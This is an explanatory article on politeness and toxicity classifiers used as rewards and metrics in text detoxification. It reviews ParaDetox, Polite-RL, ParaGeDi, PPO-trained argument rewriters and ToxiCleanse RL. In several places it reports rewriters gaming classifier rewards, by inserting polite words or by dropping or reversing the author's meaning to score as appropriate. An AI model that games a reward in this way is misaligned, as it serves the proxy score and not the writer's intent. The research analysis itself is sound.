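# Politeness and Toxicity Classifiers as Reward and Evaluation Signals in Text Detoxification

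## What politeness and toxicity classifiers score, and what detoxification requires

Text detoxification is the task of rewriting a toxic text as a non-toxic one with the same meaning. It is a form of style transfer, in which a program changes the style of a text, such as its formality or sentiment, but keeps the content. Social networks usually just block abusive messages. In PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024*, an international competition, the organisers proposed offering a neutral version instead, one that keeps the writer's meaning.

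Much detoxification research relies on classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories such as "toxic" and "non-toxic", or "polite" and "impolite", and give a probability for the result. Researchers use this probability, called the classifier score, both to train rewriting models and to evaluate their output. Whether the score is suitable for either use depends on what it measures, which can't be determined from the label names alone.

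A detoxified sentence must remove the offence, keep the original meaning and read as fluent English. *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) compares several systems on the sentence "your types of examples are idiotic". A program that deletes rude words returned "your types of examples are", which is incomplete. CondBERT, which masks rude words and fills the gaps with polite ones that are likely in context, replaced the criticism with praise by describing the examples as "very interesting". A model trained on human rewrites produced "Your types of examples are not good", which meets all three requirements.

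Removing toxicity can conflict with preserving meaning and fluency. *AMEND* (Wang, 2026) notes that heavy deletion gets rid of toxic words but often destroys the speaker's point or the grammar, while cautious editing can leave subtler abuse in place. A rewrite that changes the subject can be harmless and fluent but still fails because it loses the original meaning. *Detoxifying Toxic Communication* (2026) points out that detoxification is stricter about preserving meaning than, for instance, turning formal prose into casual prose. Researchers usually score non-toxicity, meaning preservation and fluency separately and then multiply the scores.

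The PAN organisers restricted their competition to explicit toxicity, meaning obscene or rude words in a message that also has neutral content worth keeping. They left out sarcasm, passive aggression and plain hatred of a group, because a rewriter can hardly make the intent of such messages harmless while keeping what they say.

### How a classifier arrives at a score

To build a toxicity classifier, people first label texts using a definition of toxicity. The best-known definition comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that has run a free scoring service called Perspective API since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is "likely to make someone ...". Critics dispute the link between toxicity and leaving, but the definition has shaped most of the data in the field. The service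 closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Human raters then label the texts. The documentation of Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, describes the scheme behind Jigsaw's public datasets: up to ten people rate each comment, on a scale that includes "Very Toxic" and "Toxic", and their pooled ratings become the label. Training comes next. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a model that first learned general patterns of language by filling in missing stretches of web pages and online comments. Jigsaw and Google then trained it on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. The model reduces each comment to a single number *z* and squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1:

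p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the model so as to shrink the gap between *p* and the human label *y*, which it measures by the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For any given *y*, this loss is smallest when *p* equals *y*. If seven in ten raters called a comment toxic, *y* is 0.7, and training pushes the comment's score towards 0.7 regardless of how bad the comment is.

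Pooling the ratings merges "Toxic" and "Very Toxic" into one label, the share of raters who chose either, so a score of 0.9 does not mean "very toxic". A mild jibe that all ten raters call toxic gets a higher label than a veiled threat that only six of ten recognise. For example, one comment in the training data, from Hugging Face's *toxicity probability* dataset of comments from news sites, has a value of 0.91. Its author was objecting to people who "smear an entire religion over these few idiots". The comment is rude, but far less severe than the worst things people post.

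Sources disagree about what a toxicity score means. According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. They note that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, so a score reflects the model's confidence under an even split that no real comment section resembles. Under either interpretation, the score does not measure severity, which has to be assessed separately. Perspective offers a "Severe Toxicity" score, and the annotators who produced Tatar rewrites for *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also marked each original as moderately or highly toxic.

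To turn a classifier's probability into a yes or no, someone has to pick a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. Logacheva and colleagues treated a sentence as toxic when their classifier's confidence exceeded 0.8, whereas a reply in the GitHub discussion recommends 0.7 as a starting point. A comment that scores 0.75 is toxic only under the lower threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent remarks. Thresholds also hide differences between scores, since rewrites that score 0.49 and 0.01 both pass at a threshold of 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers have tended to set the threshold study by study, often without reporting it.

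### What a politeness classifier scores

In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) propose a theory to explain why speakers of unrelated languages phrase delicate things in such similar ways. The theory is based on "face", a person's public self-image. People want others to like and approve of them (positive face), and they want to act without others imposing on them (negative face). Requests, criticisms and refusals threaten one or the other, so speakers soften them.

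eLanguages' teaching page *Social interaction and face* illustrates the options with a traveller stuck at a bus stop without money. "Give me some money!" is a request with no softening. "Be a pal" appeals to friendship, which is positive politeness. Apologising and then asking "could I possibly borrow some money until tomorrow?" is negative politeness, since it plays down the imposition. The traveller can also mention being out of cash and hope somebody takes the hint.

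*A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) applied this theory to requests that Wikipedia editors had left on one another's talk pages and that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had posted as comments. The resulting Stanford Politeness Corpus contains 4,353 rated requests from Wikipedia and 6,604 from Stack Exchange. Each has exactly two sentences, and the second is the request itself, which ends in a question mark. Five raters living in the United States scored each one by imagining that a co-worker had emailed it to them and moving a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". Because people use sliders differently, the researchers put each rater's scores on a common scale before averaging the five. The averaged scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7.

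The ratings broadly support the theory. Wikipedia requests that included thanks averaged 0.87, and those that showed deference ("Nice work so far on your rewrite") averaged 0.78. Requests with indirect openings such as "By the way" averaged 0.63 and those with apologies 0.36, while requests that began directly, with phrases like "So can you", averaged −0.43. Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence averaged 0.49, but those with "please" at the start, where it tends to introduce an order, averaged −0.30.

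The researchers then trained a classifier on these markers and on the individual words of the requests. It labeled 83.79% of Wikipedia requests correctly, compared with 86.72% for a new set of human raters. On Stack Exchange, the classifier scored 78.19% and the raters 80.89%. The classifier came close to human accuracy, but the test was easy because it used only the most polite and least polite quarters of the requests. People often disagreed about the middle half. For Wikipedia, all five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite in only 8% and 3% of cases in the two middle quarters. The classifier was also less accurate on a site it hadn't been trained on, scoring 67.53% on Stack Exchange after training on Wikipedia alone.

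Its score is also a probability between 0 and 1. A politeness score of 0.9 means the classifier estimates a 90% probability that a request belongs with the polite extreme rather than the rude one. The training data included no correct label for ordinary requests that are neither warm nor cold.

### Polite and non-toxic are different targets

The four sentences in the table below show how politeness differs from toxicity. The blunt remark comes from *Pay Attention to Your Tone* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a dataset of polite rewrites. The friendly swearing comes from the documentation of Discourse, a maker of forum software. The other two examples are invented.

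| Sentence | Is it polite? | Is it toxic by Jigsaw's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| "You've got these terms all wrong." | No, it is blunt | No |
| "Thank you so much for a question only a fool could ask." | In form, yes | Yes |
| "I f*****g love you man" | Not in form, though it is warm | No, but Perspective's standard model flags it |
| "The library closes at six." | Neither polite nor impolite | No |

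A rewriter (the model that produces the detoxified text) can leave the remark about terms alone if its target is non-toxic text, but not if its target is politeness. Wang and colleagues give the polite version as "I think you might be mistaken with these terms." A rewriter optimized for a high politeness score might even add a greeting to the sentence about the library's closing time, which needed no change. The courteous insult might instead go uncorrected. Gratitude was the strongest marker of politeness in the Stanford data, so a classifier built on such markers could reward the sentence's opening and miss the rest. With friendly swearing, a rewriter optimized against the standard toxicity score might delete a word that offended nobody.

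Making a text polite also changes its meaning more than making it non-toxic does. In one rewrite that human reviewers accepted for Wang and colleagues, "This is the dumbest idea I have ever heard" became "I am not sure this is a good idea," which removes the insult but also most of the speaker's certainty. Making a text polite means rebuilding the sentence, while making it non-toxic often means changing only a word or two. BLEU, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100, allows a rough comparison. Unedited toxic sentences in ParaDetox score about 54 against the human rewrites, while unedited impolite sentences in the politeness dataset score about 24.

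Researchers do not always distinguish politeness from non-toxicity. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov et al., 2025) describes data collection in 15 languages under a task headed "Rewrite text in a polite way", although the instructions under it were to write a non-toxic text.

### Parallel data, and the alternative to it

The most direct way to train a rewriting model is to show it pairs of sentences, each with a toxic original and a version cleaned up by a person, called the reference rewrite. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, so for ParaDetox, Logacheva and colleagues paid crowd workers to write them. They used a toxicity classifier to select 21,000 English sentences to start from, 7,000 each from Reddit, Twitter and Jigsaw's collection of comments, so classifier scores shaped the data before the rewriting began.

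The work consisted of three tasks. In the first, workers rewrote a sentence to make it inoffensive while keeping its meaning, or pressed a button marked "I can't rewrite the text". In the second, other workers judged whether the rewrite meant the same as the original. In the third, workers checked the rewrite for insults and swear words. Writers were paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for a refusal only if at least one other worker had also refused that sentence. Three to five people checked each rewrite, and the researchers kept only labels with an estimated confidence above 90%.

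The final ParaDetox dataset contains 12,610 toxic sentences with 20,437 rewrites, collected at a total cost of $811.55. The researchers set aside 671 pairs for testing and inspected them by hand. About 40% of the original sentences dropped out, and not at random. A question like "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" has little content besides the insult, so nobody can remove the offence and keep the meaning. ParaDetox therefore contains only sentences that people managed to detoxify. The workers mostly edited lightly, averaging 1.36 changes per sentence, though some unnecessarily replaced neutral words such as "dead" with euphemisms.

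A model can learn from these pairs by imitation. Reinforcement learning does not strictly need reference rewrites. The rewriter, also called the policy, produces its own attempts and is trained to raise the reward, a number assigned to each attempt. A classifier score can serve as the reward. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty penalizes the rewriter during training for moving its output probabilities away from those of its starting model.

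## The case for training rewriters on a classifier's score

The main reason to train a rewriter on a classifier's score is that pairs of toxic and detoxified texts are scarce. The 2024 PAN competition covered nine languages, but only English and Russian came with large training sets, of about 19,700 and 11,100 examples. The organisers also set aside 1,000 pairs in each language for development and testing. Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy explain in *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (2024) that they worked only on English and Russian because those languages had good public datasets.

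Labelled single texts are much easier to find than toxic texts paired with rewrites, because labelling a comment takes far less work than composing and checking a rewrite. Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021), in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, could draw on about 2 million labelled comments from Jigsaw. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, describe manually annotating toxic content as ethically sensitive.

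The cost argument is fairly weak for short English sentences. ParaDetox works out at about four cents per rewrite, which most research groups could afford. The argument is stronger for longer texts and for related tasks that have no paired dataset. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, had no paired data for rewriting whole arguments from online debates. They hired five people at $15 an hour to rewrite just 225 arguments, and used those rewrites only for comparison.

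Supporters also value classifier rewards because a classifier can score any sentence the model writes, including its failures. A model that learns by imitation is instead trained to reproduce the words of a reference rewrite. If the reference is "Your types of examples are not good", training pushes the model away from "These examples don't work", although that is just as acceptable.

Reinforcement learning can train a rewriter on a classifier's score because it needs only a number for each finished sentence. The usual training method calculates how a tiny change in the rewriter's weights would change the score, which doesn't work here because the rewriter chooses discrete words, and a tiny change in the weights either switches a word or leaves it the same.

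### Four places to use a score

Researchers can bring a classifier score in at four points:

- before training, to label or select the texts that the rewriter learns from
- during writing, to shift the probabilities of the next word
- after writing, to choose among several finished versions
- during training, as the reward for sentences the rewriter has produced itself

Using a classifier's score as a reward is the most demanding use of the classifier, because it runs throughout training on machine-written sentences that may look less and less like the ones it learned from. Labelling is the least demanding, since the classifier runs only once, on sentences that people wrote.

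*Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) compared labelling, steering and reward using the same classifier and the same conversations. The task was to generate a polite next line in a conversation, not to rewrite an existing one, so the models had no original meaning to preserve.

### Three ways to make a dialogue model polite

Niu and Bansal first built a politeness classifier from 5,480 requests at the polite and impolite extremes of the Stanford Politeness Corpus. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the sentence word by word in both directions, so that each word's representation reflects the words around it. A convolutional network (CNN) then slides small windows along the sentence to detect short patterns and keeps the strongest match for each. The classifier outputs one probability for "polite" and one for "rude".

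Trained only on Wikipedia requests, this LSTM-CNN correctly labelled 85.0% of new Wikipedia requests and 70.2% of Stack Exchange requests. An earlier CNN without the LSTM stage scored 85.8% and 66.4%. The gain on Stack Exchange mattered more than the small loss on Wikipedia because Niu and Bansal were about to apply the classifier to film scripts, which resemble neither site. They retrained it on the whole dataset for that use.

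The dialogue data consisted of 245,000 three-turn exchanges from film scripts. A base model learned to produce the third turn from the first two. The scripts had no politeness labels or polite alternatives to the lines, so the models could learn about politeness only through the classifier.

**Fusion** steers the choice of words. Niu and Bansal ran the classifier over all the film replies, kept those that scored above 0.8, and trained a separate language model on them. At each step *t* of a new reply, they mixed the word probabilities of the two models:

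p_t = α p_t(dialogue) + (1 − α) p_t(polite)

They set α to 0.5. Half of the probability of every word therefore came from a model that had no access to the conversation.

**Label fine-tuning** (LFT) uses the classifier's score to label training data. Niu and Bansal put an artificial "politeness" word before each conversation and multiplied its vector (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model) by the classifier's score for the reply that followed. The dialogue model learned which kinds of reply go with which scores, so a user can choose the score after training. At settings of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, human raters gave the replies average politeness ratings of 3.70, 3.15 and 1.19 out of 5.

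**Polite-RL** uses the score as a reward. Its training loss has two parts:

L = L_ML + β L_RL

The maximum-likelihood part, L_ML, teaches the model to imitate the reply *y\** in the script, given the conversation *x*:

L_ML = −Σ log p(y\*_t | y\*_1, …, y\*_(t−1), x)

For the reinforcement part, the model samples a reply *yˢ* of its own and the classifier scores it:

L_RL = −(R − R_b) Σ log p(yˢ_t | yˢ_1, …, yˢ_(t−1), x)

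The reward *R* is the classifier's probability that the sampled reply is polite, and the baseline *R_b* is fixed at 0.5. If a reply scores 0.9, the factor *R* − *R_b* is 0.4, and reducing the loss makes every word of that reply more likely in the same context. If it scores 0.2, the factor is −0.3 and every word becomes less likely. A reply that scores 0.5 leaves the model unchanged. In this simplest form of the policy gradient method, every word in a reply gets the same factor, including words that had nothing to do with its politeness.

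Niu and Bansal set β to 2 after some light tuning. They also tried a baseline that rewards a sampled reply only if it is more polite than the model's most likely reply, but the fixed baseline gave better replies. They suspected that the moving baseline drives a model towards a few generic and very polite lines.

Two human raters then scored replies to 300 conversations for politeness and dialogue quality (relevance and coherence). The comparison included two systems that did not generate new text. One retrieved the best-matching polite line from the scripts, and the other, Generic-10, always answered with one of ten stock phrases such as "thanks for the answer."

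| System | Use of the score | Politeness (1–5) | Dialogue quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| Fusion | Selects texts for a model that steers word choice | 3.23 | 3.05 |
| LFT | Labels the training data | 3.63 | 3.39 |
| Polite-RL | Reward | 3.50 | 3.54 |
| Retrieval | Selects existing lines | 3.57 | 3.15 |
| Generic-10 | None; people chose the phrases | 3.66 | 2.99 |

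Generic-10 had the highest politeness rating and the lowest quality rating, so politeness alone is easy to achieve. Fusion lost quality, and its gain in politeness was not statistically significant. LFT and Polite-RL were significantly more polite than the base model, without a significant change in quality.

These results support learning from a classifier's score, but they give weaker support for using it as a reward. LFT used the classifier only before training, and its politeness did not differ significantly from Polite-RL's. It can also produce rude or neutral replies on request, whereas a reward pushes a model in one direction. Niu and Bansal justified the reward by arguing that many remarks don't invite a polite reply, and that a model should then be as polite as the context naturally allows instead of aiming for a set score. Their example is "What's your name?", where the sensible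 answer is just the name.

To see what drove the reward, Niu and Bansal measured how strongly the classifier's output depended on each word of a sampled reply. Their plots show that it depended strongly on "smart", "sir" and two instances of "sorry", which correspond to deference, polite address and apology in politeness theory. The reward therefore drew on real politeness strategies, although a model could raise its reward just by adding such words. The classifier also made some odd mistakes on film dialogue, giving "they were in a car accident" a politeness score of 0.10 and "excuse me, does that flask belong to this man?" a score of 0.03.

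The problem is harder in rewriting than in dialogue. In one exchange about a man whose lips twist into a smile, Polite-RL replied "your lips are so beautiful", complimenting the wrong person. This mistake is only strange in conversation but would make a rewrite fail. Polite-RL also had 245,000 real replies to imitate through L_ML. A rewriter without parallel data has no such examples, so its designers need another way to preserve meaning.

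### ParaGeDi: steering a paraphraser

Dale and colleagues used a paraphraser, a model that restates a sentence in other words, to preserve meaning. Ordinary paraphrases are easier to collect as training data than detoxified ones. Their system, ParaGeDi, leaves the paraphraser unchanged and uses a smaller language model to steer it away from toxic words as it generates text.

The smaller model is style-conditional. It learns from single labelled texts, each with a code in front that marks it as toxic or non-toxic, and can then estimate how likely a string of words is under either code. Comparing the two estimates gives the probability that the text so far belongs to the non-toxic class, so the language model doubles as a classifier. ParaGeDi combines it with the paraphraser as follows:

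P(y_t | y_<t, x, c) ∝ P_para(y_t | y_<t, x) × P_style(c | y_t, y_<t)

Here *x* is the toxic original, *y_<t* is the rewrite so far, *y_t* is a candidate for the next word, and *c* is the non-toxic class. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The program rescales the products so that the probabilities of all candidate words add up to 1.

Suppose the paraphraser gives "idiotic" a probability of 0.5 and "bad" a probability of 0.3. If the style-conditional model puts the chance of a non-toxic text at 0.05 with "idiotic" and 0.9 with "bad", the products are 0.025 and 0.27, so "bad" scores higher. An ordinary classifier could also estimate these chances, but it would have to score the sentence again for every word in the vocabulary, whereas the style-conditional model produces probabilities for all possible next words at once.

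ParaGeDi uses a score again after it has generated several complete rewrites, when a toxicity classifier helps to pick one. Dale and colleagues trained a separate classifier for testing, so that the model grading the output had not also helped to select it.

Steering avoids retraining the paraphraser, and its strength is easy to adjust. But if the paraphraser gives almost no probability to a good polite wording, multiplying by the style score won't make that wording likely to be chosen. Paraphrasing also rewords the harmless parts of a sentence, and Yu and colleagues criticise methods of this type for drifting from the original intent. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) also uses steering but edits more locally. It compares a language model of non-toxic text (the "expert") with one of toxic text (the "anti-expert"), masks the words on which they disagree, and uses both models to help fill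 the gaps.

### Rewriting arguments with PPO

Ziegenbein and colleagues trained the rewriter with a reward that covers both style and meaning. They aimed for "appropriateness", which is broader than non-toxicity. An argument can be inappropriate because of toxic emotions, because its author shows no commitment to the discussion, or because readers can't follow it.

The starting corpus contained 2,191 arguments annotated by people, 1,182 of them as inappropriate. An appropriateness classifier trained on this corpus then labelled another 49,417 arguments and marked 35,537 as inappropriate, which became the training inputs for the rewriter. The classifier's score was therefore used twice, first to select the data and then as part of the reward.

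The researchers prompted an existing model instead of training one on paired examples. They compared several language models and chose an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, which they prompted to make each argument more appropriate with minimal changes. The model could already do this to some extent, so reinforcement learning only had to improve it.

The score for a rewrite *ŷ* of an argument *x* is a weighted sum:

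r(x, ŷ) = α · c_sim(x, ŷ) + (1 − α) · c_app(ŷ)

Here c_app is the appropriateness classifier's score, and c_sim is BERTScore, which compares the two texts through numerical representations of their words in context. In a weighted sum, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. With α at 0.5, a perfectly appropriate rewrite that keeps little of the content (c_app = 1.0, c_sim = 0.2) scores 0.6, and so does a faithful rewrite that is still rather offensive (c_app = 0.4, c_sim = 0.8).

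The full reward subtracts a KL penalty:

R(x, ŷ) = r(x, ŷ) − β log [π_RL(ŷ | x) / π_PRT(ŷ | x)]

The fraction is the rewrite's probability under the model in training, π_RL, divided by its probability under the prompted starting model, π_PRT. The penalty grows as training makes a rewrite more likely than it was at the start. Ziegenbein and colleagues set β to about 0.0019. If training had doubled the probability of every word in a 100-word rewrite, the penalty would be about 0.13. Since *r* ranges from 0 to 1, a penalty of that size discourages drift but still allows a lot of it.

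The model was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more stable policy gradient method than the one in Polite-RL. PPO adds a second network, the value model, which estimates how much reward to expect given the text so far. A word's advantage, *A*, is the reward that follows it minus this estimate. Training makes a word more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so words no longer all get the same credit.

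PPO also limits the size of each update. It divides the word's new probability by its old one to get a ratio ρ, and maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the model gains nothing in that update from raising a good word's probability by more than 20%. Clipping restrains single steps, while the KL penalty restrains the total distance from the starting model.

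Ziegenbein and colleagues trained four versions of the rewriter with different weightings, including one trained on appropriateness alone. Fifteen native English speakers judged the results, with five judgements for each rewrite or pair of rewrites. In one study, they rated each rewrite from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, preservation of meaning and fluency. In the other, they compared rewrites in pairs, and the researchers used these comparisons to rank the six versions of each argument.

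| Source of the rewrite | Appropriateness | Meaning kept | Fluency | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, appropriateness only | 3.77 | 2.65 | 4.16 | 1.89 |
| PPO, appropriateness weighted more | 3.50 | 2.96 | 3.77 | 2.43 |
| PPO, equal weights | 3.15 | 3.38 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
| PPO, similarity weighted more | 2.70 | 4.75 | 2.89 | 5.15 |
| Starting model, no PPO | 3.22 | 4.17 | 3.40 | 4.32 |
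| Human rewriters | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.82 | 3.18 |

As intended, each shift in weight towards appropriateness raised the human ratings for appropriateness and lowered those for meaning, from 4.75 to 2.65. The automatic measures moved the same way. According to the classifiers, the version trained on appropriateness alone made 96% of the inappropriate arguments appropriate, but its BERTScore similarity to the originals was 0.253, compared with 0.620 for the starting model. It kept almost none of the original wording, scoring 0.048 on a measure of word-level overlap.

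The method looks worst in the results for the version with equal weights. According to the classifiers, this version raised the share of successful rewrites from 62% to 83%, and it had the best overall automatic score. But human raters scored it lower on average than the starting model for appropriateness, meaning and fluency. It did slightly better than the starting model in the pairwise ranking (4.01 against 4.32, where lower is better), so the two human studies also don't fully agree with each other.

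Raters preferred the version that kept the least meaning, ranking it first for 44.9% of the arguments. In the pairwise study, they judged overall quality and appropriateness, which may favour a well-written text over a faithful one. Some raters commented that rewrites occasionally neutralised or reversed the author's position, for instance by changing "not" to "is" or adding counterarguments. Short arguments were especially prone to this. Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that they asked readers, not writers, and a writer is more likely to object to a rewrite that argues for the other side.

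The study supports a limited case for classifier rewards. A prompted model, existing classifiers and unpaired texts are enough to train a rewriter whose output readers like and find more appropriate. But the versions readers liked best departed furthest from what detoxification requires.

### ToxiCleanse RL: a toxicity reward on top of paired data

Najafi and colleagues applied PPO directly to detoxification in ToxiCleanse RL, their entry in the 2024 PAN competition. They first trained a version of Mistral 7B, an open language model, on the competition's paired English and Russian data, then continued training with PPO. The classifier therefore supplemented the paired data rather than replacing it.

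The reward was the non-toxic output of a toxicity classifier minus a KL penalty for drifting from the model trained on pairs. Najafi and colleagues used the classifier's raw output, before conversion to a probability between 0 and 1, so a non-toxic sentence might score +3.5 and a toxic one −2.8. Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a guide to making a model's own text less toxic, also recommends raw outputs because training ran more smoothly with them than with probabilities.

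The sigmoid function, which converts a classifier's raw output into a probability, suggests why the raw output can work better as a reward. A raw output of 3.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.97, and an output of 7 to 0.999. Moving from the first to the second doubles the raw reward but raises the probability by only about 0.03, which gives a model trained on probability little reason to improve further. The drawback is that raw outputs have no upper limit, so a model can always earn more reward by sounding even less toxic.

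The table compares the model's scores on the development data before and after PPO. ChrF measures how much the short character sequences in the output overlap with those in a reference rewrite, and the competition used it as the fluency component of the joint score, J.

| Language and training | STA | SIM | ChrF | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, pairs only | 0.796 | 0.875 | 0.745 | 0.518 |
| English, pairs then PPO | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.760 | 0.541 |
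| Russian, pairs only | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.760 | 0.470 |
| Russian, pairs then PPO | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.499 |

The gains are small, and their pattern is unexpected given the reward. PPO rewarded only non-toxicity, but style accuracy rose by 0.012 in English and not at all in Russian. Similarity and ChrF, which were not part of the reward, improved in both languages. Najafi and colleagues attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning in general, without isolating a cause, and leave a similarity reward to future work. The toxicity reward did not damage meaning here, perhaps because the KL penalty kept the rewriter close to a model already trained on human rewrites.

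In the competition's manual evaluation of 100 texts per language, ToxiCleanse RL came second in English with a score of 0.89 and seventh in Russian with 0.70. People judged only the final system, so these results show that a rewriter trained this way can perform well, but not how much PPO contributed.

### What has followed

Newer systems still learn from classifier scores, but many have dropped PPO. *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (2024) turns the scores into preferences instead. Its model writes ten candidate rewrites of a sentence and keeps the five most likely. A program scores each by multiplying its similarity to the original by a toxicity classifier's score, and the model learns to prefer the best candidate to a rejected one. Multiplication is stricter than Ziegenbein and colleagues' weighted sum, since a rewrite with a similarity near zero gets a total near zero however polite it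 is. The same product also selects the final answer when the system is in use. In *Learning from Response not Preference* (2024), a language model paraphrases unpaired texts and trains on even less information, a classifier's yes-or-no response to each attempt.

Other researchers have kept reinforcement learning and made the reward more detailed. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, judge individual edits as well as the whole text. An edit passes if it keeps the meaning of its sentence, does not harm the grammar and resembles the way people edit. The reward combines the share of edits that pass with the appropriateness of the argument after applying only those edits. A change that makes the argument more appropriate by altering its meaning should therefore earn nothing. They trained with group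 relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that Yu and colleagues had already applied to detoxification.

Human raters compared four versions of 100 arguments. They ranked the 2024 model with equal weights last in 72% of cases and the new model, after 11 rounds of revising its own output, first in 82%. Individual edits stayed close to the sentences they changed, but they added up, and the similarity of the whole argument to the original fell by 0.243 between the first round and the last.

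Much of the progress since 2024 came from a better starting point. The new system builds on Llama 3.1, whose edits raters scored 4.29 out of 5 for preserving meaning before any reinforcement learning. The score was 4.41 after training, compared with 3.13 for the 2024 model. Of the trained model's improvements over plain Llama, only the one in fluency was statistically significant. GPT-5, with the same prompt and no extra training, made 62% of the arguments appropriate according to the classifier, compared with 42% for one round of edits from the trained model. The trained model's edits passed all three checks slightly more often (67% against 62%). Because a prompted model can do this well, the shortage of paired data is a weaker reason to train on a classifier's score.

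Some recent work skips training. In AMEND, Wang prompts one small language model to rewrite a sentence in three ways: with minimal edits, in a firmer but civil tone, and as a full paraphrase. Wang then prompts the same model to score each candidate for toxicity, meaning and fluency. The program discards any candidate that scores below 0.72 for meaning or 0.70 for fluency, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum in which non-toxicity counts for 55%. On 100 ParaDetox sentences, the best single prompt had an automatic joint score of 0.539, and choosing among the three versions raised it to 0.589. The minimal edit was chosen 57% of the time.

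## The case for grading rewrites with a classifier

Researchers grade rewrites with classifiers mainly because people can't grade enough of them. For ParaDetox, Logacheva and colleagues scored 15 systems automatically but had people assess only five, on 200 sentences each. Three assessors judged the toxicity, meaning and fluency of every rewrite, which took 3,000 readings in total. Automatic scoring also allowed an experiment that would have been tedious to grade by hand, in which they retrained BART, a language model suited to rewriting, on datasets of different sizes. Training on 1,000 pairs gave a joint score of 0.62, compared with 0.68 for the full dataset. They cautioned that this result needs further checking because it relies only on automatic scores.

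Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024) describe human grading at a larger scale in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*. They set up separate rating jobs for toxicity, meaning and fluency in each of nine languages. Raters had to get at least 65% right on 20 practice tasks and again on 10 exam tasks. The organisers then mixed in questions with known answers and banned people who repeatedly answered too fast.

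With three raters per item, the English rating jobs cost 2.6 cents an item for toxicity, 1.6 cents for meaning and 2.3 cents for fluency, or 6.5 cents per rewrite. At those prices, rating all 5,400 of one system's test rewrites would cost about $350. Competition organizers could pay that for a final ranking, but a developer who tries dozens of settings a week could not pay that much or wait for the ratings each time.

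Human ratings also depend on who does the rating. The ParaDetox assessors were language-processing researchers with a good command of English, yet their agreement was only 0.64 for toxicity, 0.67 for meaning and 0.68 for fluency, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. A different panel would probably have given somewhat different scores. A fixed classifier is reliable in the sense that it always gives the same text the same score, but it can also repeat the same error every time.

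Supporters also argue that a shared classifier makes results comparable. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer*, complained that each detoxification study picks its own automatic measures, sometimes arbitrarily. If two studies use different classifiers, the system with the higher score may have had the more lenient one. The PAN organisers released their toxicity classifier and scoring script, so anyone can score a new system the same way as earlier ones. The scoring platform for TextDetox (2025) also has a post-evaluation phase with no closing date.

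### Three scores and their product

The usual automatic evaluation gives each rewrite three scores between 0 and 1. Style accuracy (STA) is a classifier's score for whether the rewrite is non-toxic. Content similarity (SIM) measures how close the rewrite is in meaning to the original. A model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and SIM is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is close to 1 when they are similar. Fluency (FL) is meant to measure how grammatical and natural the rewrite is.

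The joint score, J, multiplies the three for each rewrite and then averages over the test set. For *n* originals *x_i* with rewrites *y_i*:

J = (1/n) Σ STA(y_i) × SIM(x_i, y_i) × FL(y_i)

Researchers multiply the three scores because a rewrite has to meet all three requirements, and excellent grammar doesn't make up for lost meaning. The table shows invented scores for three rewrites of an invented sentence, "This moronic plan will bankrupt the town and everybody knows it."

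| Rewrite | STA | SIM | FL | Simple average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy deletion: "Everybody knows it." | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Near copy: "This moronic plan will bankrupt our town and everybody knows it." | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Balanced: "This bad plan will bankrupt the town and everybody knows it." | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

The balanced rewrite clearly has the highest product of the scores, although it is not the best on any single score. Its lead over the heavy deletion is 0.20 on the product, compared with only 0.06 on a simple average.

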